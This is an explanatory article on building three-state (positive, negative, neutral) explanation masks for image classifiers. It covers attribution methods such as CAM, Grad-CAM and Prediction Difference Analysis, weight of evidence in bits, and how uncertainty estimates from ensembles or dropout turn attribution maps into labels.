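# Three-state explanation masks: marking image regions positive, negative or neutral, and comparing them across classes

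## Attribution maps, class scores and two kinds of uncertainty

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as "dog" or "tennis ball". An attribution map explains one of those scores by giving each region of the picture (a pixel, a patch or a larger segment) a number for how much it contributed. A three-state explanation mask sorts these regions into those that certainly count for the class, those that certainly count against it, and neutral ones where the evidence is inconclusive. No standard method goes by this name. Anyone can produce the mask by applying a rule to an existing attribution map, provided they also have an estimate of how reliable its numbers are.

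### From pixels to probabilities

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network is small and old by current standards, but its steps from picture to answer are easy to follow.

The network receives a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 96 small filters across the grid. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly one visual pattern occurs at each place. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, and pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves 96 grids of 55 by 55. Four more layers of this type follow. The network's second layer responds to corners and colour edges, and its fourth to things like dog faces. The output of the fifth layer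 is 256 grids of 6 by 6, and the last layers combine these 9,216 numbers into one raw score per class, called the logit.

A logit means little by itself. Bhaskhar (2020), in *Interpreting logits*, gives the case of a class A with a score of 5.0 and a class B with −2.1. A wins, but it would also win if B had 4.999, and the two situations are plainly different. The softmax function brings out the difference by turning all the logits $S_1, \dots, S_C$ into probabilities that sum to one:

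$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

With B at −2.1, class A gets a probability of 0.999; with B at 4.999 it gets 0.50.

Softmax assumes that exactly one class is right. A chest X-ray can show two diseases at once, so the usual choice there is a sigmoid, $\sigma(S_c) = 1/(1+e^{-S_c})$, which turns each logit into a separate yes-or-no probability. Google's *Neural networks*, a course page on classification, uses a picture of a pear as an example. Four sigmoids give 0.34 for apple, 0.18 for orange, 0.84 for pear and 0.07 for grape, which add up to 1.43. A softmax version of the network gives 0.19, 0.12, 0.63 and 0.06, which must sum to one.

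Softmax affects explanations as well as predictions, because a region can raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the logit of "cat". *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits for this reason to generate images typical of a class, and many attribution methods also start from the logit.

### Three ways to make an attribution map

The most direct way to measure a region's attribution is to cover the region and see how much the class score changes. If $x$ is the picture and $x_{\setminus r}$ is the same picture with region $r$ covered, the region's attribution for class $c$ is $S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus r})$, or the same difference in probabilities. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. The top class stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it became "tennis ball" when the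 square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. The method requires running the classifier again for every position. The result also depends on what covers the region, since the network can respond to the grey square itself.

Gradients avoid the repeated runs because one backward pass through the network gives the rate at which the score changes with each pixel value. Simonyan and colleagues used these rates, $w = \partial S_c / \partial I$, to approximate the logit near the given image by a linear function, $S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b$. But a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removal. For example, if a unit outputs $\max(0,\, 1-a-b)$, its output and gradient are both zero once $a+b$ exceeds 1, although removing both inputs would raise the output to 1. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes this as the saturation problem.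 Path methods such as Integrated Gradients address it by comparing the image with a reference image and dividing the whole difference in score among the pixels, but they require choosing the reference.

The third approach weights the network's internal feature maps. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, called it class activation mapping, or CAM. It applies to networks that sum (or average) each of the last feature maps over all positions and then form the logit as a weighted sum of the results. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_k^c$ for that feature map's weight in class $c$. Collecting the weighted values cell by cell, instead of feature map by feature map, gives

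$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}, \qquad S_c = \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}.$$

The cells of the map $M^c$ add up exactly to the logit, leaving aside a bias term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero, so each cell's value is its share of the score.

Most networks of the time lacked this structure, and rebuilding them to fit usually cost Zhou and colleagues one or two points of classification performance. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by getting the weights from gradients. For each feature map $A^k$ they averaged the gradient of the logit $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions:

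$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

These weights are only a partial linear approximation of the layers above, so in general the map no longer adds up to the logit. The map is also coarse, typically with 14 by 14 cells in Grad-CAM, each covering 16 by 16 pixels when the map is stretched over a 224 by 224 pixel image.

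### One class per map, and two signs

Each of these maps is made for one chosen class. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues' map for "dome" highlights the round upper part, and their map for "palace" highlights the flat part below. Selvaraju and colleagues made separate maps for a cat and a dog in one picture. They also showed that maps made for different classes don't always differ much. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method popular at the time, produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog".

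Single-class maps have a subtler problem. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity varies with the image. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work by Srinivas and Fleuret to point out that the gradient of one logit can therefore have almost any structure while the network's predictions stay the same. A map for "dog" alone may contain much that has nothing to do with distinguishing dogs from other classes.

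Attribution scores can be negative. For example, a ball next to a dog may lower the logit for "Pomeranian", in which case both the removal formula and the CAM formula give the ball a negative score. Many displays discard the sign. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values, which makes strong evidence against a class look like strong evidence for it. The ReLU in Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because they wanted only the features that support the class and reasoned that negative pixels probably belong to other objects. They also found that localisation got worse without it. The ReLU therefore suits locating an object, but it removes the values that a mask with a negative state needs.

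The usual last step is to rescale the remaining scores to run from 0 to 1. Suppose four regions have scores of +6 (face), +1 (fur), 0 (grass) and −4 (ball). After the ReLU and the rescaling, these become 1, 0.17, 0 and 0, so the grass and the ball look the same on the map. Each map is divided by its own maximum, so a 1 on the "dog" map and a 1 on the "cat" map may represent different amounts of evidence.

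Thresholding such a display already gives a kind of mask. To draw boxes around objects, Zhou and colleagues kept the cells above 20 per cent of the map's maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues kept those above 15 per cent. These cut-offs are conventions about brightness and don't account for whether a cell's score would persist if someone retrained the network.

### Sure of the class, unsure of the map

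Predictive uncertainty is the classifier's uncertainty about which class the image belongs to. Attribution uncertainty is uncertainty about the size or sign of a region's score on the map. Attribution uncertainty can be high even when predictive uncertainty is very low.

Two training runs of the same simple network could compute the logit for "dog" differently, the first as 4 × head + 0 × body and the second as 0 × head + 4 × body. For a photograph with a clear head and a clear body, each counting as 1, both networks give a logit of 4 and a sigmoid probability of 0.98. Yet one attribution map puts everything on the head and the other puts everything on the body, and the difference can't be seen from the probability alone.

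Real networks show milder versions of this. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 copies of one network on small-image datasets, varying the random starting weights, the order of the training data, the dropout noise (a randomising step in training, described below) or all three at once. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, every pool's average accuracy was between 85.7 and 86.8 per cent. They compared two models' maps of an image only if the models had similar accuracy and predicted the same class for it, and counted how many top-scoring features the maps shared. The maps still varied by an amount they call "non-negligible", with consistent trends across four attribution methods. Varying the starting weights generally changed the maps most, though on images the sources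 of randomness differed little in their effects. The measure includes only the highest scores, so it cannot show whether the negative regions are stable.

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) retrained networks with different random seeds and tested whether a simple second classifier could identify, from the attribution scores alone, which of two networks had produced them. Their consistency measure is 1 when the second classifier can only guess and 0 when it is always right. A network with 99.4 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits scored 0 and a larger one for chest X-rays scored 0.33, while support vector machines, an older technique with far less randomness in training, scored 0.94. A score of 0 does not mean that the maps highlight different regions, because a faint, systematic difference spread over the whole image would be enough to identify a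 network even if the same regions ranked highest each time. The overlap count of Apicella and colleagues is therefore more relevant to masks.

The choice of attribution method is another source of uncertainty, even when the network is not retrained. *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a dog behind a book. One network classified the photograph as "greyhound" with a probability of 35 per cent. The plain gradient map highlights the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book, and there is no correct map to check either against.

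### Noise, ignorance and repeated outputs

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from wrong labels or overlapping classes in the data, as when a blurred photograph could equally show a dog or a wolf. More photographs of the same quality do not reduce it, but *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring something extra can. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, for instance of a breed that is rare in the training set, and it should shrink as training data accumulate.

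The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is disputed. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), it depends on the chosen family of models, because a richer model can resolve what a simpler one treats as noise. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues against the idea that epistemic uncertainty is whatever more data would remove. Some uncertainty involves no noise and remains after any amount of the usual kind of data, but disappears with a single observation of another kind. If every dog in the training photographs stands on grass and nothing else does, more such photographs will never settle whether the label goes with the dog or the grass, but one photograph of a dog on a beach will. One network could learn to label the dog and another the grass. They could agree on every photograph of the usual kind and still produce opposite attribution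 maps.

To estimate epistemic uncertainty one needs several outputs for the same image, and there are three common ways to get them.

- **Bayesian neural networks** replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution that reflects the training data. Each run draws one set of weights and gives one output, though the distribution has to be an approximation because, as *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) notes, the exact calculation is intractable.
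- **Ensembles** consist of several ordinary networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Each member gives one output, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training, so that every run of the same image passes through a slightly different network.

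*Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (2025) used five ensemble members but 25 or 100 dropout runs. Ensembles tend to give better-calibrated probabilities than single models, but they multiply the computation needed for training. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that a five-member ensemble took about four times as long per image as a dropout model, but that dropout tended to mark large areas as vaguely uncertain.

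With $K$ outputs $p_1, \dots, p_K$ in hand, a standard formula splits predictive uncertainty in two. It uses entropy, $H$, which for two classes runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even split):

$$\underbrace{H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If two networks both assign equal probability to "dog" and "wolf", the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one assigns all its probability to "dog" and the other to "wolf", the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. A single network provides only its own entropy, which fits the view, quoted in *Position* (2026), that softmax entropy reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty. The head-and-body pair described above has a total uncertainty of 0.13 bits and exactly zero disagreement. The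 conflict between the two maps can be found only by comparing them, however finely predictive uncertainty is divided.

The same $K$ runs can supply them, one map per run, but this step is easy to skip. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) estimates uncertainty from an ensemble but takes its Grad-CAM maps from a single member, the one with random seed 42. A reader who sees a high-confidence ensemble score beside one of these maps cannot tell whether the other members would have highlighted the same tissue.

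## What makes a region positive, negative or neutral

A three-state mask needs a scale on which zero means "no evidence" and one unit means the same amount in every picture. Maps rescaled to run from 0 to 1 lack both properties. Weight of evidence has them. It is the log-odds of a class with the region in the picture, minus the log-odds without it:

$$W_r(c) = \log_2 \frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c\mid x_{\setminus r})}{1-p(c\mid x_{\setminus r})}$$

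As before, $x$ and $x_{\setminus r}$ are the picture with and without region $r$, and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of the class. Base-2 logarithms give values in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds.

### Counting evidence in bits

Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.80. The odds are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are 2 bits. If the probability drops to 0.50 without the dog's face, the log-odds drop to 0, so the face contributes +2 bits. If the probability rises to 0.94 without a ball next to the dog, the log-odds rise to almost 4, so the ball contributes about −2 bits. If the probability drops to 0.79 without a patch of grass, the grass contributes only 0.09 bits.

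The face and the ball have equal weights, although the probability changed by 30 percentage points in one case and 14 in the other, because log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 is a change of 0.06 bits, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 is a change of about 1 bit, since it halves the remaining probability from 0.02 to 0.01.

For a sigmoid output, the log-odds are the logit, so the weight in bits is the difference between two logits, divided by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69). For a softmax output, the log-odds of "dog" also depend on every other logit.

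*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) traces the measure to Charles Peirce in 1878 and to the statistician I. J. Good, who popularised it from 1950 on. In the paper's example, a fever doubles a patient's odds of having flu, so it counts as one bit of evidence for flu, however common flu is that month. The paper also reports interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners who used a tool that displayed such weights. Most understood the weights, but some confused a negative weight with a negative value of the feature itself, and two gave wrong answers as a result. Someone looking at an image mask could make a similar mistake by reading a certain-negative region as a place where the object is missing.

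A weight becomes a label once there is a cut-off and some measure of how far to trust the number. Let $L_r$ and $U_r$ be the lower and upper ends of an interval for the region's weight at a stated error level, and let $t \ge 0$ be the smallest weight that matters. Then

$$\text{label}(r) = \begin{cases} \text{certain-positive} & \text{if } L_r > t \\ \text{certain-negative} & \text{if } U_r < -t \\ \text{neutral} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

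With $t = 1$ bit, a face whose interval runs from 1.4 to 2.6 is certain-positive. A ball whose interval runs from −3.8 to −0.2 is neutral, even though its best estimate is −2.

The cut-off is a convention. According to Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, Good suggested 2 as a rule of thumb for which weights are worth showing. A weight of 2 is a fourfold change in the odds if measured in bits, but more than sevenfold in natural logarithms, so a cut-off without a unit is ambiguous. *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation* (2020) derives a positive mask and a negative mask from one attribution map by shifting the scores and passing them through a sigmoid. Pixels outside both masks form a kind of middle state, but it depends only on the size of the scores, not on their reliability.

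*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) points out that a model's log-ratio is a proper weight of evidence only if the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match real frequencies. An overconfident network's log-odds are too extreme. If it assigns +2 bits to a face, that number describes the network and may overstate how strongly such a face indicates a dog.

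### Prediction Difference Analysis

The formula requires the probability of the class without the region, but an ordinary network cannot process a picture with a hole in it. In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed a way round this for classifiers in general: fill in many possible values for the missing feature and average the resulting probabilities. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted the idea to image maps under the name Prediction Difference Analysis. The quantity they estimate is

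$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus r}) = \sum_{x_r} p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r),$$

where the sum runs over everything that could plausibly appear in the region, given the rest of the picture.

The procedure slides a window of 10 by 10 pixels over the image. At each position, it draws ten random replacements for the window from a normal distribution conditioned on the surrounding pixels in a 14 by 14 patch. The classifier processes all ten altered images. The procedure then averages the ten probabilities, computes the weight of evidence and assigns it to every pixel in the window. Because the windows overlap, most pixels receive 100 weights, and the final map shows the average for each pixel.

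For a 224 by 224 image, this takes more than 460,000 runs of the classifier. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

Their maps show evidence for the class in red and evidence against it in blue. For a picture that one network correctly classified as a cockatoo, the bird's facial features are red and parts of its body are blue. They suspect the network took the white body as evidence for its second choice, "white wolf". The sign can also differ between networks. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), an earlier version of the work, reported that a penguin's head counted for "penguin" in one network and against it in another.

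Because the procedure draws replacements from a region's surroundings, a region gets a large weight only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. For example, the procedure replaces a patch of plain brown fur with more brown fur, so the patch gets a small weight even if the classifier relies heavily on the fur as a whole.

The size of the window matters too. Zintgraf and colleagues found that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, though they had expected none. However, they found the signs hard to interpret at that scale and recommend larger windows for seeing which parts of an image count for or against a class. This is a reason to apply three-state labels to patches or segments instead of pixels.

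### Pointwise mutual information and information gain

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, kept the comparison with and without a region but changed both of its parts. They drew the replacements from a trained neural network, because the normal distribution produced such unnatural patches that the probability could fall even when only background was missing. They also compared probabilities instead of odds:

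$$\mathrm{PMI}_r(c) = \log_2 \frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c\mid x_{\setminus r})}$$

This is the pointwise mutual information between the region and the class, given the rest of the picture. It always has the same sign as the weight of evidence, but not the same size. In the example above, the face gets +0.68 bits instead of +2, and the ball gets −0.23 instead of −2. With a cut-off of one bit, the face would therefore be positive on a map of weight of evidence but neutral on a map of mutual information. Changing the class from "dog" to "not a dog" only reverses the sign of the weight of evidence, but it also changes the size of the mutual information, which for the face becomes −1.32 bits.

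Negative scores on these maps often have a clear explanation. One network mistook an ox for a hartebeest, an African antelope. On the map for "ox", the face is positive and the horns are negative. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the training pictures, in which every hartebeest had horns but some oxen did not. In a picture of a bell tower, the bell supports the class "bell cote" and the clock opposes it, because the clock is evidence for "analog clock".

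Their second map does not belong to any class. For each region it averages the mutual information over all classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities:

$$\mathrm{IG}_r = \sum_c p(c\mid x)\, \mathrm{PMI}_r(c)$$

A region's information gain measures how much the region changes the classifier's probabilities across all classes. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the region leaves every probability unchanged. A region that is neutral for one class can therefore still have a large information gain. Suppose that a region leaves "dog" at 0.5 but raises "cat" from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers "wolf" from 0.4 to 0.1. The region scores zero on the map for "dog", but its information gain is 0.6 bits.

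Yi and colleagues also tested whether the negative regions hold a classifier back. They removed growing portions of the negative evidence from ImageNet photographs, and the average probability of the top class rose. Since a patch gets a negative score because the probability rises without it, the test mainly confirms that the effects persist when many patches are removed together.

An older experiment supports the same conclusion with a different kind of map. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method that passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. For pictures of a handwritten 3, they computed each pixel's score for the class "8" and inverted the pixels with the most negative scores. After enough inversions, the network classified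 the 3s as 8s. The same procedure made 4s only moderately more like 9s, and the altered pictures looked like noisy blobs on sticks.

### The region by itself

One can also do the reverse, hiding everything except the region and checking the classifier's output. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) defines a region to look for in each case. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification, and the smallest sufficient region is the smallest part that allows one on its own. For a photograph of a seal, the sufficient region contained little more than bits of a face with whiskers. People would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier was over 90 per cent confident. The destroying region was much larger because it had to cover all the evidence for "seal".

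*What You See is What You Classify* (2022) describes a network that produces a separate mask for each class. The classifier kept a high probability for a class when only the area under that class's mask was visible, but became "completely uncertain" when the mask of another class was used. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) applies the idea to text and trains for this uncertainty by favouring masks where the words outside the mask push the class probabilities towards equality. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) looks for the smallest set of pixels that suffices for a class, and finds visibly different pixels for each of two plausible classes in a picture of an ice-cream sundae. Whether a set of pixels suffices depends on what fills the hidden area. Over ten images, the average probability of the class was 0.68 with a grey filling and 0.93 with a blurred one.

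A classifier is "uncertain" about a class at the neutral point, which in general is the base rate, the probability of the class before anyone looks at the picture. For a balanced yes-or-no question, this is 0.5. Bach and colleagues measure their scores from this point, which they call the "state of maximal uncertainty", and *The Mathematics of Questions* (2025) likewise has log-odds of zero there. But a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes and no information should give each class 0.001. *Informative Class Activation Maps* (2021) accounts for the number of classes, $M$, by adding $\log M$ to the log-probability, so that the score is zero at $1/M$.

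Comparing a region's probability with 0.5 can mislead. If a region by itself gives "dog" a probability of 0.10 among 1,000 equally likely classes, the comparison makes it look like evidence against "dog", even though it has raised the probability a hundredfold from 0.001. Similarly, for a yes-or-no classifier of a disease that affects one patient in a hundred, an output of 0.5 may look undecided, but the odds of disease are 99 times what they were at the start.

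With the right zero point, the region by itself also has a weight of evidence:

$$V_r(c) = \log_2 \frac{p(c\mid x_r)}{1-p(c\mid x_r)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c)}{1-p(c)}$$

Here $x_r$ is the image with only the region visible, and $p(c)$ is the base rate. Both $W_r$ and $V_r$ are legitimate, but they can give different results.

*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a picture with two dogs. Suppose a balanced dog detector returns 0.95 for the whole picture and 0.94 if either dog is missing. Removing one dog lowers the evidence for "dog" by only 0.28 bits, so with a cut-off of one bit both dogs are neutral under the removal rule, and the mask shows no evidence for "dog" anywhere. Either dog alone raises the detector's output from 0.50 to 0.94, an increase of almost 4 bits, so both are positive under the region-alone rule.

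Context can also turn a region into evidence. Bach and colleagues found that the blank space at the top of a handwritten 4 counts strongly for "4", because a 9 would have a stroke there. A blank patch on its own would hardly suggest any digit. A region can even be negative in context and positive alone. The ox's horns count against "ox" in the full picture, but horns alone would plausibly raise the probability of "ox" above one in a thousand, because teapots and trucks don't have horns.

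Both rules come from the same formula. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that the total weight of evidence is a sum over regions, where each region's weight depends on which regions were counted before it. The region counted first contributes the weight it has on its own, $V_r$, and the region counted last contributes its removal weight, $W_r$. In the picture with two dogs, whichever dog is counted first gets 3.97 bits and the other gets 0.28.

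Some methods fall between these extremes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats how to summarise a region's effect as a basic choice in any such method, and lists Shapley values as an option. They average a region's contribution over all possible orders, which gives each dog 2.1 bits and makes both positive. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) describes a method that removes one segment at a time and recalculates the importance of the others after each step, so the second dog goes from nearly irrelevant to decisive once the first is removed.

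### What the middle colour has meant

Displays with a positive, a negative and a middle state have existed for about a decade. Their makers have given the middle different meanings.

Bach and colleagues (2015) call pixels with scores near zero neutral. When they inverted those pixels in pictures of digits, the score of the correct class fell only very slowly, so the pixels mattered little to the result. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies the same method to words and describes words that fall between positive and negative as "rather uninvolved and irrelevant".

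In 2016, Zintgraf and colleagues made maps in red, blue and transparent, where the transparent parts are supposed to have had no influence on the prediction. A year later, the group applied the method to brain scans and coloured only the points whose weight exceeded 15 per cent of the maximum. If the strongest point on such a scan has a weight of 4 bits, a point with 0.5 bits stays blank, although it changes the odds by about 40 per cent.

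Averaging can make scores near zero even harder to interpret. In *Towards computational fluorescence microscopy*, Binder, Bockmayr and colleagues (2018) applied the method of Bach and colleagues to microscope images of breast cancer tissue. They computed a map for each of many overlapping tiles and averaged these maps to cover the whole slide. A score near zero in the averaged map can mean that the tiles gave no evidence there, or that positive scores from some tiles cancelled negative scores from others.

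Other displays fix the amount of colour in advance. The brain maps in *Investigation of Deep-Learning-Driven Identification of Multiple Sclerosis Patients Based on Susceptibility-Weighted Images* show only the highest and the lowest percentile of the scores, so about 98 per cent of each scan is blank, regardless of how strong the evidence there is. visualime, a software package for LIME (a method that approximates the classifier near one image with a simpler model), colours about 20 per cent of the image by default. It also leaves negative segments uncoloured unless the user chooses a colour, so with the default settings the strongest evidence against a class looks the same as no evidence.

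### Four reasons for a neutral label

Even without such display rules, a region can be neutral for at least four reasons, which a second measurement can usually distinguish.

| Reason | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| No effect | The class probability stays the same whatever replaces the region |
| Opposing effects that cancel | Smaller pieces of the region have clear weights with opposite signs |
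| Undecided classifier | The region by itself leaves the class near its base rate |
| Unstable estimate | The sign changes when the calculation is repeated |

A region can be relevant even if removing it has almost no effect. Removing either of the two dogs changes little because the other dog supplies the same evidence, whereas the grass in the first example may contribute nothing. Testing a region by itself distinguishes these cases. Information gain also reveals regions that don't affect the chosen class but shift probability between the other classes.

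Positive and negative evidence can cancel within a region, depending on where its borders lie. A segment that contains the ox's whole head combines a face that counts for "ox" with horns that count against it, so the sum may be close to zero. Evidence can also cancel at a single pixel in Prediction Difference Analysis, which averages the weights of all the windows that cover the pixel. A pixel with +2 bits from half of its windows and −2 bits from the other half averages to zero, the same as a pixel that had no effect in any window.

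A classifier can be undecided about a region because it contains too little evidence for any class (vacuity) or because it contains strong evidence for competing classes (dissonance). How such a region is marked depends on the list of classes. Yi and colleagues found that the face of a snow leopard supports both "snow leopard" and "tiger". If those are the only two classes and the classifier gives each a score of 0.5 from the face alone, the face is neutral for both. With 1,000 classes, the same scores make it strongly positive for both.

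Instability comes partly from the small number of random replacements. Suppose that "dog" has a probability of 0.60 for the full picture, and that half of the possible replacements for a region raise it to 0.95 while the other half lower it to 0.25. The average is 0.60, so the region's true weight is zero. If seven of ten random replacements give the high value, the estimated weight is −0.9 bits, and if only three do, it is +0.8 bits. About a third of all sets of ten are at least this uneven.

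Opinions differ on how much this matters. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) calls the ten samples in Prediction Difference Analysis "a source of error". Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference with more samples, and Yi and colleagues found that maps made with few samples were almost identical to maps made with 1,024. But both groups compared whole maps, by eye or by correlation, and the strongest regions dominate such comparisons. A weak region could change sign unnoticed, and weak regions are the ones near the boundary between neutral and a signed label.

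Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, use weight of evidence to measure how stable an explanation is. They run a randomised attribution method many times on the same input, pick the most important features from the average result, and count how many individual runs select exactly that set. For a set of three features, they start from a probability of 1/8. If nine runs in ten agree, the evidence for the set is 6 bits; if five agree, it is 2.8 bits. Their selection procedure assumes scores without signs, such as absolute values. A feature that alternates between strongly positive and strongly negative would therefore look perfectly stable, so a three-state mask would need a version that accounts for sign.

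A mask with a single neutral colour doesn't show why a region is neutral. For example, a doctor might see a grey patch on a mask for "pneumonia". If the patch has no effect, the doctor can ignore it when explaining the classifier's answer. If opposing effects cancel, the patch may contain the most important evidence in the image, and dividing it into smaller regions would reveal that evidence. If the estimate is unstable, more computation might turn the patch red or blue. And if the classifier's output for the patch alone favours neither answer, the patch may still matter in combination with the rest of the lung, as the blank space at the top of a 4 matters in combination with the strokes.

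## Measuring how certain an attribution is

The labelling rule needs an interval for each region's score, but most attribution methods return a single number. One can get an interval by making many maps of the same image for the same class, changing something random each time, such as the network's starting weights or the patches that fill a hidden region. Each region then has a list of scores, and their spread indicates how reliable they are.

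### From repeated maps to labels

For each region, take the average $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of its scores. The interval from $m-2s$ to $m+2s$ contains about 95 per cent of the scores if they follow a normal distribution. With no minimum effect size ($t=0$), a region gets a positive or negative label only if its interval excludes zero. Four regions with scores in bits show how this works:

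| Average | Standard deviation | Interval | Label with $t=0$ | Label with $t=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 to 3.0 | certain-positive | certain-positive |
| −1.5 | 0.4 | −2.3 to −0.7 | certain-negative | certain-negative |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 to 3.2 | neutral | neutral |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.01 to 0.03 | certain-positive | neutral |

The last region's sign is certain but its effect is trivial, since 0.02 bits change the odds by 1.4 per cent. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, explain that zero is a poor boundary for neural networks because the output depends on every input value, so any change to a region alters it at least slightly. With precise enough measurements, almost every region would be marked positive or negative. A minimum effect size, such as the 0.5 bits in the last column, prevents this.

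A region whose interval contains zero may still have an effect. The third region may do nothing, or it may multiply the odds by nine. An effect is shown to be negligible only if the whole interval lies between $-t$ and $t$. A region with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 meets this condition at $t=0.5$, because its interval runs from −0.1 to 0.3. Both regions are neutral, but the third needs further measurement.

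The right interval also depends on what "certain" means. If the maps come from separately trained networks and the interval is two standard deviations, nearly all the networks give a certain-positive region a positive score. The standard error, $s/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ maps, measures how precisely the maps determine the average. With 100 maps, the third region has a standard error of 0.1, so the interval for its average runs from 1.0 to 1.4. The average is clearly positive, yet about one network in nine gives the region a negative score. For a single network with a random explanation method, the standard error is the better choice because the spread is measurement noise, which averaging reduces.

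### Maps from many networks

Each source of repeated maps varies some things and holds others fixed. The intervals can only reflect what varies.

| Source | What changes between maps | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Starting weights, order of training data | Training images, architecture, attribution method |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units the network switches off | One set of trained weights |
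| Laplace approximation | Weights, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network | The neighbourhood of that network |
| Bayesian LIME and SHAP | The altered images that the method samples | The whole classifier |

In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025) applied the first three sources to the same task. They drw 100 maps per image and took percentiles of each pixel's scores across the maps. A positive value in the 5th-percentile map, which they call the Intersection, means that the pixel has at least that score in about 95 per cent of the maps. The 95th-percentile map, the Union, also includes pixels that have high scores in only a few maps.

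These two maps are enough to make a three-state mask. A pixel is certain-positive if its 5th percentile is above zero and certain-negative if its 95th percentile is below zero. The band between these percentiles contains 90 per cent of the maps' values at that pixel. A 95 per cent band runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

Bykov and colleagues tested the percentile maps on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, where the evidence should lie on the digit. With an ensemble, almost all of the positive score in the Intersection map fell on the digit, compared with 94 per cent in the average map and 77 per cent in the Union map. But the Intersection map missed much of the digit. On a measure of how well each map ranks digit pixels above background pixels, where guessing gives 0.5, it got 0.16 and the Union map got 0.88. The Intersection map probably did worse than chance because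 scores vary most on the digit, which pushes their 5th percentile below zero there. Therefore only a negative 95th percentile, not a negative 5th, indicates evidence against the class.

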